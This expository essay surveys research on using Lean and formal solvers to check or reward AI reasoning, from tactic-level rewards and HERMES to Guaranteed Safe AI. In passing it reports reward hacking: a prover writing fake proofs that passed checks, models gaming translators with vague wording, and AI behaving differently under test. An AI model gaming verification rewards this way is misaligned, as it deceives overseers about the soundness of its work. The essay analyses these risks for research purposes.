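### Rewarding a model that writes Lean

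A model learning to write Lean proofs usually gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if it doesn't, so a proof that goes wrong at the last tactic gets the same reward as one that goes wrong at the first. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds a score for each tactic, using the error messages Lean already produces.

The model writes several proofs of the same theorem. If Lean accepts a proof, every tactic in it scores 1. If Lean rejects it, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. The tactics after the error may be fine in themselves, but the model wrote them to follow a step that had failed.

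The training procedure then subtracts the group's success rate from each score, so failing at an easy theorem is penalized more than failing at a hard one. It applies this adjusted score only to the first token of each tactic (a token is a word or part of one). That token is usually the tactic's name, such as "rw", and the choice of tactic largely determines how the proof continues.

Kim and Yun started from STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters. They allowed 64 attempts at each problem in MiniF2F, which consists mainly of competition problems, and in the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet. The table gives the share of problems solved:

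| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Training with both tactic and outcome rewards helped on MiniF2F but not on ProofNet. With a second prover, the advantage over outcome-only training on MiniF2F was only 0.4 points. These gains are small, but they require almost no extra computation because Lean has to check the proofs anyway. Tactic scores affect how well the model learns without changing how certain a finished proof is.

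### A valid step can lead nowhere

Lean tactics often work backward from the goal. To prove that x² ≥ 0 for every real x, a model might use a tactic that replaces this goal with x² > 0. Lean accepts the tactic because x² > 0 implies x² ≥ 0. But x² > 0 is false when x is 0, so no continuation can finish the proof.

A model can also write valid tactics that neither help nor harm the proof, such as proving 1 + 1 = 2 over and over. If every valid tactic earned a positive reward, the model could collect rewards this way without proving the theorem. Kim and Yun's scores prevent this in failed proofs, where even a valid tactic scores below zero. In an accepted proof, a pointless tactic still scores 1, like every other tactic.

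Rewarding validity is therefore different from rewarding progress. Lean checks validity, while many process reward models measure progress, because their training labels record how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. Combining the two measures seems natural, and researchers have tried it with reasoning in ordinary prose.

### Safe: four verdicts on a step

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, built a system that chooses the best of five prose solutions to a mathematics problem. It works like this:

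1. A language model splits each solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement for each step, with the facts that the step relies on as assumptions.
3. An automated prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement.
4. The step gets one of four states: no check needed, formalization failed, proved, or formalized but not proved.
5. A very small neural network reads the sequence of states and estimates how likely the final answer is to be right.
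6. Safe combines this estimate with the score from an ordinary process reward model.

In one problem, a shirt's sale price is $14.40, which is 60% off, and the model concludes that the original price was $36. In Lean, this becomes the statement that if the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36. Lean can confirm this arithmetic, but the 0.4 comes from the translator's reading of "60% off". A translator that misread this as "60% of the original price" would write 0.6, and Lean would also confirm the resulting original price of $24.

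Liu and colleagues tested Safe with several models on grade-school, competition and college problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results for two of the models were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Most common answer of five | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Best process reward model tested | 58.1% | 79.8% |
| Formal states only | 55.1% | 78.9% |
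| Safe | 60.0% | 80.4% |

Combining any two scorers would probably give some of Safe's advantage. When Liu and colleagues combined the same process reward model with an outcome reward model instead, Llama reached 59.6%.

The states are also weak evidence about individual steps. Safe formalized 30,809 of 43,652 steps and proved 25,017, or 57% of all the steps. Proved steps came from solutions with the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps that were formalized but not proved. A missing proof can mean that the step is false, that the translation is wrong or that the prover isn't good enough, and Safe can't distinguish these cases.

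Safe therefore uses a neural network instead of rejecting every solution with an unproved step. The network is trained on whether final answers were right. It uses Lean's verdicts to predict that outcome, and its prediction lacks the certainty of the individual verdicts.

### HERMES: checking while the model reasons

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while the model is still reasoning. The model can pause after an important step and send it to a formalizer, which writes it in Lean. The Lean statement must compile. A language model then translates it back into words and compares the translation with the original step. If they match, a prover tries to prove both the statement and its negation.

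The model gets a verdict of proved, disproved or undecided for the step. It can revise a disproved step, and after an undecided verdict it can try another approach or continue more carefully. Trying to prove a step's negation is a clear improvement on Safe, because it can distinguish a false step from a hard one.

Ospanov and colleagues compared HERMES with other methods on four sets of problems. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reasoning model:

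| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 95.8% | 50.0% | 79.8% | 25.6% |
| Most common answer of five | 97.6% | 60.0% | 80.8% | 26.1% |
| Safe with a newer formalizer and prover, best of five | 96.6% | 60.0% | 80.1% | 30.3% |
| HERMES, one solution | 98.4% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 33.6% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a difference of ten percentage points there is three questions. Even so, HERMES scored highest on all four sets while writing one solution instead of five. Telling a model about a mistake while it can still fix it seems more useful than choosing among finished solutions.

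HERMES doesn't certify those solutions, though. It checks only the steps the model selects, an average of 5.5 per MATH problem and 10.4 per AIME problem. The prover found proofs for 87% of the formalized steps on MATH and 76% on AIME. Human experts judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH and 80% on AIME.

### JURY-RL: checking only the answer

Safe and HERMES do not change the reasoning model's parameters. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Lean to train a model on problems without giving it the correct answers. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. A formalizer turns the question and this answer into a Lean statement, a second model checks the translation, and a prover looks for a proof. If the prover finds one, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

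After training on 7,500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% on nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability, up from 29.5%. Training on the true answers gave the same average. Rewarding the most common answer without any check gave 41.4%, and using a language model as the judge gave 41.6%.

A prover can sometimes judge an answer more accurately than a language model, as one example shows. The problem is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y. The correct answer is 1152, at x = 8 and y = 6. The language model judged this answer wrong after assuming, supposedly by symmetry, that x = y. The Lean pipeline proved that 1152 is correct.

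But this is outcome supervision. The prover writes its own proof without access to the eight solutions, so a solution that reaches 1152 through invalid reasoning still gets full credit.

JURY-RL also gives a good measure of how much translation reduces certainty. The answers its pipeline accepted were right 84.5% of the time, even though Lean had accepted a proof of some statement in every case. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the formalizer and the translation check, not to Lean.

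### PRoSFI: reasoning in a structured form

Another way to avoid a bad translator is to have the reasoning model write the formal version of each step itself. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first asked Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning in prose and then a complete Lean proof for logic puzzles from the ProverQA collection.

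Only 13.77% of the outputs earned the full reward on the hard puzzles and 4.35% on an extra, harder set, although the final answers were right 92% and 83% of the time. The model was too small to write Lean reliably, and it had few successes to learn from. When a proof did compile, it often consisted of a single call to "simp", a general-purpose simplification tactic. Such a proof shows that the conclusion follows, but it has almost nothing to do with the steps in the prose.

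The PRoSFI method has the model fill in a short record for each step, with four fields: a label, the earlier steps or premises the step uses, the rule it applies, and the conclusion in formal notation. A step can use at most four others. An automatic prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from exactly the items listed, so the model never has to write a formal proof.

The reward is 1 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. The table compares training on this reward with training on the final answer alone. A solution counts as sound if its answer is right and a large language model judges its reasoning valid.

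| Training | Right answers, hard set | Sound solutions, hard set | Sound solutions, extra set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 56.1% |

The PRoSFI result is the strongest evidence in this group of experiments that formal checks can improve a model's reasoning and not just its answers. Outcome training raised the share of right answers on the hard set from 46% to 91% but left most of the reasoning unsound. PRoSFI kept the right answers and more than tripled the share of sound solutions. A model judged soundness, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole 54-point difference.

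The puzzles made the task easier in one important respect. ProverQA supplies the premises in formal notation, so nobody had to translate the problem.

### FoVer: learning from formal labels

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, a method that uses formal tools to label steps in formal problems and trains a process reward model on the labels. The reward model, rather than a formal tool, then checks reasoning written in prose.

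Suppose a model has to derive C from the premises A → B, B → C and A. It first concludes B from A → B and A, then concludes C from B and A → B. FoVer checks each step with Z3, an automatic solver that searches for a way to make the step's premises true and its conclusion false. Z3 finds none for the first step. It finds one for the second, since A and B can be true while C is false. FoVer therefore labels the second step wrong. C does follow from the original premises, but the model cited A → B where it needed B → C.

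Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 for logic problems and the proof assistant Isabelle for simple word problems to label 40,000 steps as correct or wrong. Half of the steps were wrong. They trained two small models on the labels and tested them on the human-labeled steps in ProcessBench. They measured how often each model scored a random correct step above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. One model improved from 67.4% to 77.3% and the other from 75.9% to 85.8%.

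The improvement was much smaller when they used the models to choose among seven solutions. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with one model and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the other. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on tasks far from mathematics, such as judging whether one English sentence implies another.

FoVer can score any text, including text that no one could put into Lean, but its scores on new English sentences are predictions without a guarantee, even though its training labels are certain. *VeriBound* (2026) notes that no theorem connected accuracy on formally labeled data with the error rate on unseen reasoning tasks. Such a theorem would bound an average error rate, which is useful, but it would not certify any particular solution.

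### What would a real guarantee take?

Formal checks could certify a prose solution as firmly as the kernel certifies a Lean proof only if every step had a formal counterpart with the same meaning and a proof. These counterparts would also have to fit together into one theorem with one set of assumptions.

A system's coverage is the share of steps it can formalize and decide. If coverage is below 100%, the error may be in an unchecked step. Published figures may not account for every step. HERMES's 87%, for example, counts only the steps that the model submitted and the system formalized. The translator in Safe can also mark a step as needing no check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PRoSFI's formal records may leave out part of the prose.

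Even small failure rates at each step compound over a whole solution. HERMES's figures for MATH imply an 87% chance of a proof and an 86% chance of a faithful translation at each step. If these chances are independent, every step of a five-step solution gets a proof of the right statement only about 23% of the time. With the AIME figures, this falls to 8%. These systems used formalizers from 2025, and newer ones are much better, but even if both chances were 98%, the result would be only 82%.

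Full coverage and careful translation are still not enough. Consider this argument:

> Let x be a number greater than 1. Then x − 1 is positive. So x − 1 is at least 1. So x is at least 2. So x² is at least 4. So x² + x is at least 6.

A system that translates each step separately might produce these five lemmas:

```lean
lemma step1 (x : ℝ) (h : x > 1) : x - 1 > 0 := by linarith
lemma step2 (x : ℤ) (h : x - 1 > 0) : x - 1 ≥ 1 := by omega
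lemma step3 (x : ℝ) (h : x - 1 ≥ 1) : x ≥ 2 := by linarith
lemma step4 (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ 2) : x ^ 2 ≥ 4 := by nlinarith
lemma step5 (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x ≥ 2) (h₂ : x ^ 2 ≥ 4) :
    x ^ 2 + x ≥ 6 := by linarith
```

Lean accepts all five lemmas, but the conclusion is false for real numbers, since x² + x is 3.75 when x is 1.5. This happens because x is a real number (ℝ) in the first lemma and an integer (ℤ) in the second. The text uses only the word "number", so a reader who compares any single lemma with its sentence may see nothing wrong.

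The mistake comes to light when someone tries to join the lemmas into one theorem:

```lean
theorem whole (x : ℝ) (h : x > 1) : x ^ 2 + x ≥ 6 :=
  have h1 := step1 x h
  have h2 := step2 x h1  -- error: x is real, step2 needs an integer
  have h3 := step3 x h2
  have h4 := step4 x h3
  step5 x h3 h4
```

If the problem was about integers, the author can repair the proof by changing ℝ to ℤ throughout, which makes it explicit that the theorem covers only integers. If the problem was about real numbers, the proof can't be repaired. Either way, joining the steps forces the author to choose between ℝ and ℤ, a choice that was hidden while the lemmas were separate. Joining them restores the shared context that makes local checking work in a formal proof.

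HERMES partly connects the steps of a solution. It stores the steps it has proved, picks the three most similar to the one under review, and adds them to the new Lean statement as assumptions. Without this memory, an earlier DeepSeek model's score on AIME fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, a drop of two questions. But steps with similar wording may not depend on each other logically. If a solution considers x = 3 in one case and x = −3 in another, both equations could end up as assumptions of the same lemma. They would contradict each other, and Lean would then accept any conclusion.

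PRoSFI comes closest to fully checking how the steps fit together. Each record lists what it depends on, all the records share the same premises, and the last conclusion must be the one the puzzle asks about. If the prover verifies every record and each one relies only on premises and earlier records, the answer follows from the premises by the same induction that proves the soundness theorem. This certifies the chain of records, but the prose beside it can be trusted only as far as it matches the records.

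A joined theorem can establish the conclusion even if an intermediate step was mistranslated, but rewarding the model for its actual reasoning requires translating every step faithfully.

### What pressure does to a translator

So far, the error rates have been for ordinary text. Training changes the text, because a model learns to write whatever earns the reward.

Suppose a translator turns 5% of bad steps into true statements that Lean can prove. If a model tries 60 wordings of one bad step, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning searches this way over a huge number of attempts and makes the successful wordings more common.

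Training a model on these checks would reward vague wording. If a step claims that an expression is positive "in the relevant range", the translator may choose a range that makes the claim true. Vague claims would then pass more often than precise ones, and the model would learn to make them, which is the opposite of what process supervision is for. Because the model's wording would change during training, the translator's accuracy before training could be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.

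Something similar can happen without a translator. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a Lean prover that, during training, exploited loopholes in the reward by writing fake proofs that passed the existing checks. The developers noticed the loopholes, so they were able to repair the reward and resume training from an earlier point, which largely suppressed the cheating.

Repeated revision can also create pressure, even without training. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyzed systems that keep revising a translation until it passes a set of imperfect checks. They worry mainly about wrong translations that pass every check.

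Adding a check can increase the number of wrong translations that a system returns. Suppose that on 100 problems a system returns 80 correct translations and 10 wrong ones, and finds no passing translation for the other 10. A new check wrongly rejects 5% of the correct translations, which is 4 of them. The system keeps revising those 4, and a later, wrong version may pass. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of wrong translations can rise by at most the number of correct ones that the new check rejects, in this case from 10 to 14. If the new check also catches many of the original 10, the total may well fall.

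They also show how revision can damage a translation that had the right meaning. A check must first reject the translation by mistake. The revision may then change the meaning undetected, either because no check compares the changed part with the source or because the relevant checks miss the change. The system may also keep a revision that a check has flagged for changing the meaning, because it brings the proof closer to acceptance. In their experiments, a rule that put the prover's progress first did accept such changes.

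This suggests settling the translation before trying to prove it. HERMES does this. It retries a translation that fails to compile or doesn't match the original step, but it doesn't reword a statement when the proof fails. It also seems wise not to reward the translator when a proof succeeds, and to have people inspect samples of accepted steps throughout training.

JURY-RL is less vulnerable to a model influencing the translation through its wording, because its translator receives only the question and a short final answer. But this also means JURY-RL can't supervise the reasoning steps, since a system that judges prose has to pass the model's prose to the translator.

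### What should an undecided step count for?

When the aim is to certify a solution, an undecided step has to count as a failure. Xu and colleagues count a translation as passing a check only if none of its parts fails or remains undecided.

Choosing how to count undecided steps is harder when the score is used for training. If the reward is the share of decided steps that the prover verified, a solution with one trivial sum and nine steps that nobody can formalize would score 100%. A model would then learn to write its weak steps in a form the prover can't check. Counting the nine steps as failures lowers the score to 10%.

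Taking away reward for every undecided step also punishes good reasoning in subjects where the tools are weak. Ospanov and colleagues sorted 100 steps that their prover could neither prove nor disprove and found that 30 were about geometry, compared with 7 of 100 correctly formalized steps. A model trained this way might learn to avoid geometric arguments, including correct ones.

JURY-RL provides the best experimental evidence on this question, although for answers instead of steps. At the start of training, the pipeline failed to verify the most common answer for 47% of problems, and this fell to 29% by the end. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of rewarding the eight solutions in these cases:

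| Reward when the answer is unverified | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Reward the most common answer anyway | 34.2% |
| Reward a random answer | 37.0% |
| No reward for any solution | 43.2% |
| ResZero | 43.9% |

Treating unverified answers as correct was by far the worst choice. It reduced the model's score to zero on two AIME tests. If many solutions share an answer that the prover can't verify, that answer is more likely than usual to be a common mistake, and rewarding it makes the model repeat the mistake more often.

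ResZero, the paper's own rule, gives the most common answer a slight penalty and sets the others' rewards according to how many solutions agree on each. The rewards add up to zero. In the paper's example, four solutions give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. The rewards are about −0.03 for each of the four, +0.11 for each of the three and −0.23 for the last. This keeps the model exploring, but the rewards still depend on a vote, which proves neither the most common answer nor the runner-up. ResZero did only slightly better than giving no reward with Qwen2.5-7B, and about two points better with a smaller model.

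PRoSFI is stricter, cutting the reward from 1 to 0.3 if even one step is unverified. This rule does little harm in its logic puzzles, where simple tools can usually determine whether a step follows. In geometry, the same rule would often penalize a model for gaps in Mathlib.

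## How far does the guarantee reach beyond mathematics?

PRoSFI's logic puzzles come with premises that nobody has to verify. Most arguments outside mathematics rest on facts about the world, which a proof checker can't check. When it accepts such an argument, it certifies only that the conclusion holds if the premises do. Mathematical theorems are conditional too, but they share a few axioms that people have examined for a century, while each argument about software, law or medicine needs its own premises. Most of the doubt is therefore about whether the premises are true and whether the predicates, the formal stand-ins for words such as "works" and "safe", are well chosen.

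### Is this change safe to deploy?

Suppose a company runs two online services, billing and login, and an engineer wants to release a change to the billing code:

> The change doesn't touch the login code, so login will keep working. Billing passed its tests, so it will work too. The change is therefore safe to deploy.

Here is one way to write the argument in Lean:

```lean
theorem safe_to_deploy
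    (Service : Type) (billing login : Service)
    (Edited TestsPass Works : Service → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ s, s = billing ∨ s = login)
    (h2 : ¬ Edited login)
    (h3 : ∀ s, ¬ Edited s → Works s)
    (h4 : TestsPass billing)
    (h5 : ∀ s, TestsPass s → Works s) :
    ∀ s, Works s := by
  intro s
  cases h1 s with
  | inl hb => rw [hb]; exact h5 billing h4
  | inr hl => rw [hl]; exact h3 login h2
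```

The five premises are h1 to h5. In words, the full argument has eight lines:

| Line | Statement | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing and login are the only services. | The company's inventory, if it is complete |
| 2 | The change edits no code that login runs. | A program that compares the two versions |
| 3 | If the change edits none of a service's code, the service will work. | Engineering judgment |
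| 4 | Billing passes its tests. | A test run |
| 5 | If a service passes its tests, it will work. | Engineering judgment |
| 6 | Billing will work. | Lean, from lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Login will work. | Lean, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 8 | Every service will work. | Lean, from lines 1, 6 and 7 |

Lean verifies the last three lines, which no engineer would have disputed. The formal version is still useful because it states lines 1, 3 and 5, which the English version left out. Line 5 is false as a general rule, since programs that pass their tests often have bugs. The engineer could weaken it to "will probably work", but then the uncertainties of the premises add up, as in Adams's theorem.

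Line 8 also depends on taking "safe" to mean that every service works. If the new code writes customers' card numbers to a public file, both services work and the theorem still holds.

### When new information overturns a conclusion

Suppose a colleague points out that the two services share a database, and that the new billing code will flood it with queries. The engineer would stop expecting login to work. But adding this information to the premises doesn't affect the Lean proof, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when others are added. If "login will not work" is added too, the premises contradict each other, and Lean can prove anything from them.

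The problem is line 3, which engineers use as a default, a rule they apply unless they have a reason not to. To make it strictly true, they would have to list every exception, such as an overloaded database, a full disk or an expired security certificate, and show that none applies, but in practice nobody can complete the list.

Logicians have built formal systems for default reasoning, but default steps can't be checked purely locally. In an ordinary formal proof, each line records everything it depends on. A default step also depends on the absence of any known exception, so a checker has to search all the available information, and a new fact can invalidate a step the checker has already approved.

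One simple way to handle defaults is the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it doesn't follow from the recorded facts and rules. For example, if a train timetable lists no train at 3:15, people conclude that there isn't one. In Lean, by contrast, establishing that a statement is false requires proving its negation.

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) encountered this difference in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* when they translated 187 true-or-false questions about small sets of facts and rules into Lean. Their answer key used the closed-world assumption. Lean accepted proofs of 104 of the 105 statements that followed from the rules, but disproofs of only 30 of the 82 statements that the key marked false.

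The gap was widest where they had deleted a rule that the main chain of reasoning needed. Lean confirmed all 22 of the true statements there and none of the 20 false ones. Suppose the premises are "Anne is kind" and "kind people are happy". Without the second premise, neither "Anne is happy" nor "Anne is not happy" follows. The answer key marks "Anne is happy" as false, but Lean can't prove either statement. Bao and colleagues therefore use Lean only to confirm true statements and leave the "false" verdicts to a simple program that applies the rules until nothing new follows.

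In a test with conflicting premises, OpenAI's GPT-4o (a 2024 model) was given "if A then B", A and "not B". It often noted the contradiction and then concluded B anyway. Its answers matched the answer key on only 56.0% of such questions. The step to B is an ordinary use of modus ponens, so a checker that looked only at steps would approve it. Outside mathematics, a checker should also test whether the premises are consistent.

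Laws often state a general rule in one section and exceptions in others. Catala, a programming language for law, uses the same structure. A Catala program applies the general rule unless an exception holds, reports a conflict if two exceptions of equal rank hold, and returns an empty result if nothing applies. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using language models to translate laws into an extension of Catala. The paper interprets a conflict as an ambiguity in the law and an empty result as a gap. Running a program shows which result the translated rules give in a particular case, but not whether the translation includes every exception in the law.

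### Reasoning from documents and common sense

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's reasoning about law, medicine and everyday facts. A language model translates each step into logic. Z3, the solver that FoVer used to label steps, then tests whether the step follows from what came before. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts what came before, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense.

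In their main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023:

| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise that the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. | The same statement | The question |
| In 2023, Charlie is 18 or younger. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | Common sense |
| Children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. | Children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. | The document |
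| Charlie qualifies. | None | |

Z3 can determine whether each step follows from the premises in the table, but not whether the document contains the rule about children under 21 or whether Bob is really Charlie's parent.

Choosing suitable premises is harder than it looks. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or under, the system would report a contradiction with the common-sense premise. But that premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so an age of 15 or under doesn't contradict it. To get a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, such as the current year minus the birth year, minus 1.

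The system could also make a bad step pass by inventing a premise for it. In the first row, the premise is identical to the step, which is fine because the question contains it. But if the system could always add the step itself as a premise, any consistent argument would pass. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the premises. For questions about US tax law, it judged that 93.5% of the premises from documents were supported by the text and that 83.9% of the common-sense premises were acceptable.

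A solution passes only if every step does. These are the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model:

| Questions | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing is strong evidence that the answer is right on the rule puzzles, but it raises the chance by only about three percentage points on the biomedical questions. Without the search for missing premises, the pass rates were 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, because ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated. When the model could revise its failed solutions, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy changed by less than two points. Most of the gain therefore came from making the reasoning checkable rather than from improving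 the answers.

Newer models would probably translate more steps correctly, but they would still have to choose the premises and predicates. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write arguments that a solver can check, notes that a solver can't decide whether the chosen abstraction is the one people intended. The choice of solver seems to matter much less. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) rechecked 6,129 answers to logic puzzles with three solvers other than Z3, and the model it had trained kept its advantage.

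Translating the same text several times can expose a doubtful choice. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this with requirements for medical devices. Suppose a requirement states that an alarm must sound when pressure has been high for 10 seconds. One translation might count 10 seconds in a row and another 10 seconds in total. A solver can find a case where the two give different results, and a person can then decide which was meant. *Closing the Loop* cites work outside law that reached 99% soundness by comparing repeated translations. But this comparison can't detect a misreading that all the translations share.

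*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) divides the work among an AI system, a radiologist and a solver. The AI system describes a medical image and suggests a diagnosis, and the radiologist confirms the findings. The solver then looks for a case in which the findings and a set of medical rules are all true but the diagnosis is false. If no such case exists, the diagnosis follows from the findings and the rules. The guarantee still depends on whether the radiologist read the image correctly, whether the medical rules are right and whether the report was translated accurately into logic.

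Even a valid conclusion from true premises can mislead people. If all 400 tests passed, it follows that some of them passed, but most people who read "some of the tests passed" would assume that others failed. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that fact-checking systems built on logic can't detect such cases. It suggests having language models, which tend to draw the same inferences as people, review the conclusions.

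### Verified software

Outside pure mathematics, formal checking works best on software. A program is already written in an exact language, so a theorem can be about the program itself instead of a simplified description of it. The specification, a formal description of what the program should do, plays the same role as a theorem's statement. The kernel checks that the program meets the specification, but people have to check that the specification expresses what they want.

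A large recent example is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of its main theorems, which in simplified notation is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (d : ByteArray) (lvl : UInt8) (h : d.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress d lvl) = .ok d
```

It states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In a later version, shown on slides from Lean (2026), the caller chooses the size limit.

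This is a strong property because it covers every possible input, not just a set of test cases. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The newsletter Computer Things gives a simpler example, a function called "inc" that subtracts 1. It is provably correct if the only requirement is that it turn integers into integers.

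*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip with more than 105 million automatically generated tests. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program would run out of memory when it tried to reserve that much space. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs with every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic that returns to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, it reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write data into other parts of memory.

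De Moura says in an interview that trusting a Lean result means trusting only the kernel (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). That is right for a theorem about a program, but anyone who runs the program also depends on the runtime. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation suggest asking where the verified part ends, what software the proof assumes is correct, and what the specification assumes without stating. The first question would have pointed to the archive reader, and the second to the runtime.

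Specifications can also be hard to read. Cloud companies use access policies to control who may open which files, but administrators often can't tell exactly what a policy permits. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that describes the permitted requests in readable form and uses a formal method to check how closely the description matches the policy. In a user study, the tool raised participants' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

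AI systems are starting to write specifications as well. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model turn a written policy into a Lean specification, write a program that enforces it, and prove that the program matches the specification. The proof doesn't cover the translation from the written policy to Lean. *VERAFI* (2025) translates financial rules into a solver's language but gives them to an AI agent as guidance while it reasons, instead of checking its finished answers against them. This may help the agent, but it doesn't certify any particular answer.

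### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to the effects of AI systems on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

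In the deployment example, the world model would supply premises such as lines 3 and 5, the specification would define "safe", and the verifier would check the proof, as Lean does.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI. Testers can miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and an AI system might recognize a test and behave differently during it. A proof covers every case in the model. It also doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works inside, because the verifier can check the actions or designs the AI proposes.

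The main objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus, we would need a model that predicts whether a genetic sequence could harm people. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Better physics wouldn't be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws alone.

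One reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over many steps, this bound is reassuring only if ε is tiny, and ε can't be derived from the proof; it has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

Another, less convincing reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the AI may take. The AI's predictions might also come from a neural network that no person can audit.

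They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is their most persuasive reply, and the deployment example supports it. It is a reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true.

Engineers can sometimes avoid difficult predictions by using a cautious model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe for a whole range of human behavior. For instance, if a robot arm stops whenever anything comes within reach, its designers don't need to predict what people will do, though they still need to trust the sensors and brakes. Engineers can also design a system to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify one that already exists.

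This works much less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The same advice can help one person and hurt another, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague, with disputed borderline cases. Anyone who formalizes "harm" has to draw a line that ordinary language doesn't, as they would if they had to define how many grains of sand make a heap.

One possible route for neural networks is to turn what they have learned into ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition also has an obvious specification, unlike most tasks people give to AI systems.

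The British research agency ARIA has funded a program based on these ideas since 2024. The program originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was improving so fast that the program no longer needed to train specialized models. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The program now concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as their first application.

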